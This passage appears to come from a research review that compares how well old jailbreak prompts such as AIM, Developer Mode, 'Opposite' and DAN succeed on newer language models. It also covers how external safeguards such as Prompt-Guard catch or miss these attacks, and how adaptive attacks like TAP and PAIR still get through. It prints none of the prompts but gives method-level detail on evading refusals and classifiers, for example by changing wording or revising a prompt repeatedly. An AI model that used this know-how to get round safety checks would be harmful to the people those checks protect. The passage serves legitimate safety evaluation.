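Meta's models improved steadily, and by Llama 3.1 none of the three prompts worked. DeepSeek-V3 was the newest model in the test, yet AIM succeeded on every question. A newer model is evidently not protected against a famous old prompt unless its developer makes that a priority. The Developer Mode prompts were much less useful than AIM on DeepSeek-V3, doing only slightly better than the baseline.

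The zeros are probably more reliable than the high scores. When Huang and colleagues tried the JailbreakRadar judge with a different judge model, it counted most failed attacks as successes. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and measured 94.8% agreement with human labels on 640 replies. Even if their judge was too generous, it counted no successes on Llama 3.1.

That result doesn't settle whether Developer Mode prompts still work on Llama 3.1, because Kirch and colleagues measured a 40% success rate for one on the same model at the same size. The two teams used different questions and scoring, and may also have used different wordings of the prompt. If the wording explains the difference in results, Llama 3.1 has learned to reject particular texts but remains vulnerable to others with the same structure.

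Chu and colleagues also tested eight external safeguards. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that inspects the incoming prompt, cut the average success rate of each of the three hand-written prompts to zero. OpenAI's moderation system, which had made the largest cut to "Opposite" in 2023, lowered each rate by only 0.01. Hand-written prompts are easy to spot before the model replies because they tend to resemble one another and look unlike ordinary messages. Attacks that generate new, natural-sounding text were much harder to catch. One of them, TAP, still succeeded 59% of the time with Prompt-Guard and 19% with all eight safeguards together. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless prompts the safeguards would block.

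In 2026, Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 11 older methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. One of the methods, labeled "DAN", consists of hand-written prompts from various platforms, but it is unclear from this description whether any used two personas. The researchers also noticed that small models sometimes resisted complicated attacks because they couldn't follow the instructions. To answer a two-answer prompt, a model has to keep two roles apart, so a low success rate on a small model may be partly due to this limitation and doesn't necessarily mean better safety training.

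Recent models score high against fixed attacks, but some score much lower against attacks that adapt. *aiXamine* (2026) rates resistance from 0 to 100. On a set of fixed attacks called "Jailbroken", Claude 4.5 scored 99.5, Grok 4.1 scored 99.1, GPT-5 scored 98.8 and Gemini 3 scored 94.9, compared with 84.2 for the older GPT-4o. Against PAIR, in which software keeps revising a prompt based on the model's replies, Claude 4.5 still scored 96, but GPT-5 dropped to 75, Grok 4.1 to 38 and Gemini 3 to 20. *aiXamine* does not score two-persona prompts separately. An unchanged "Opposite" prompt from 2023 would be a fixed attack, and these models resist most of those. But the PAIR scores suggest that several would be much easier to jailbreak for someone willing to keep revising the prompt.
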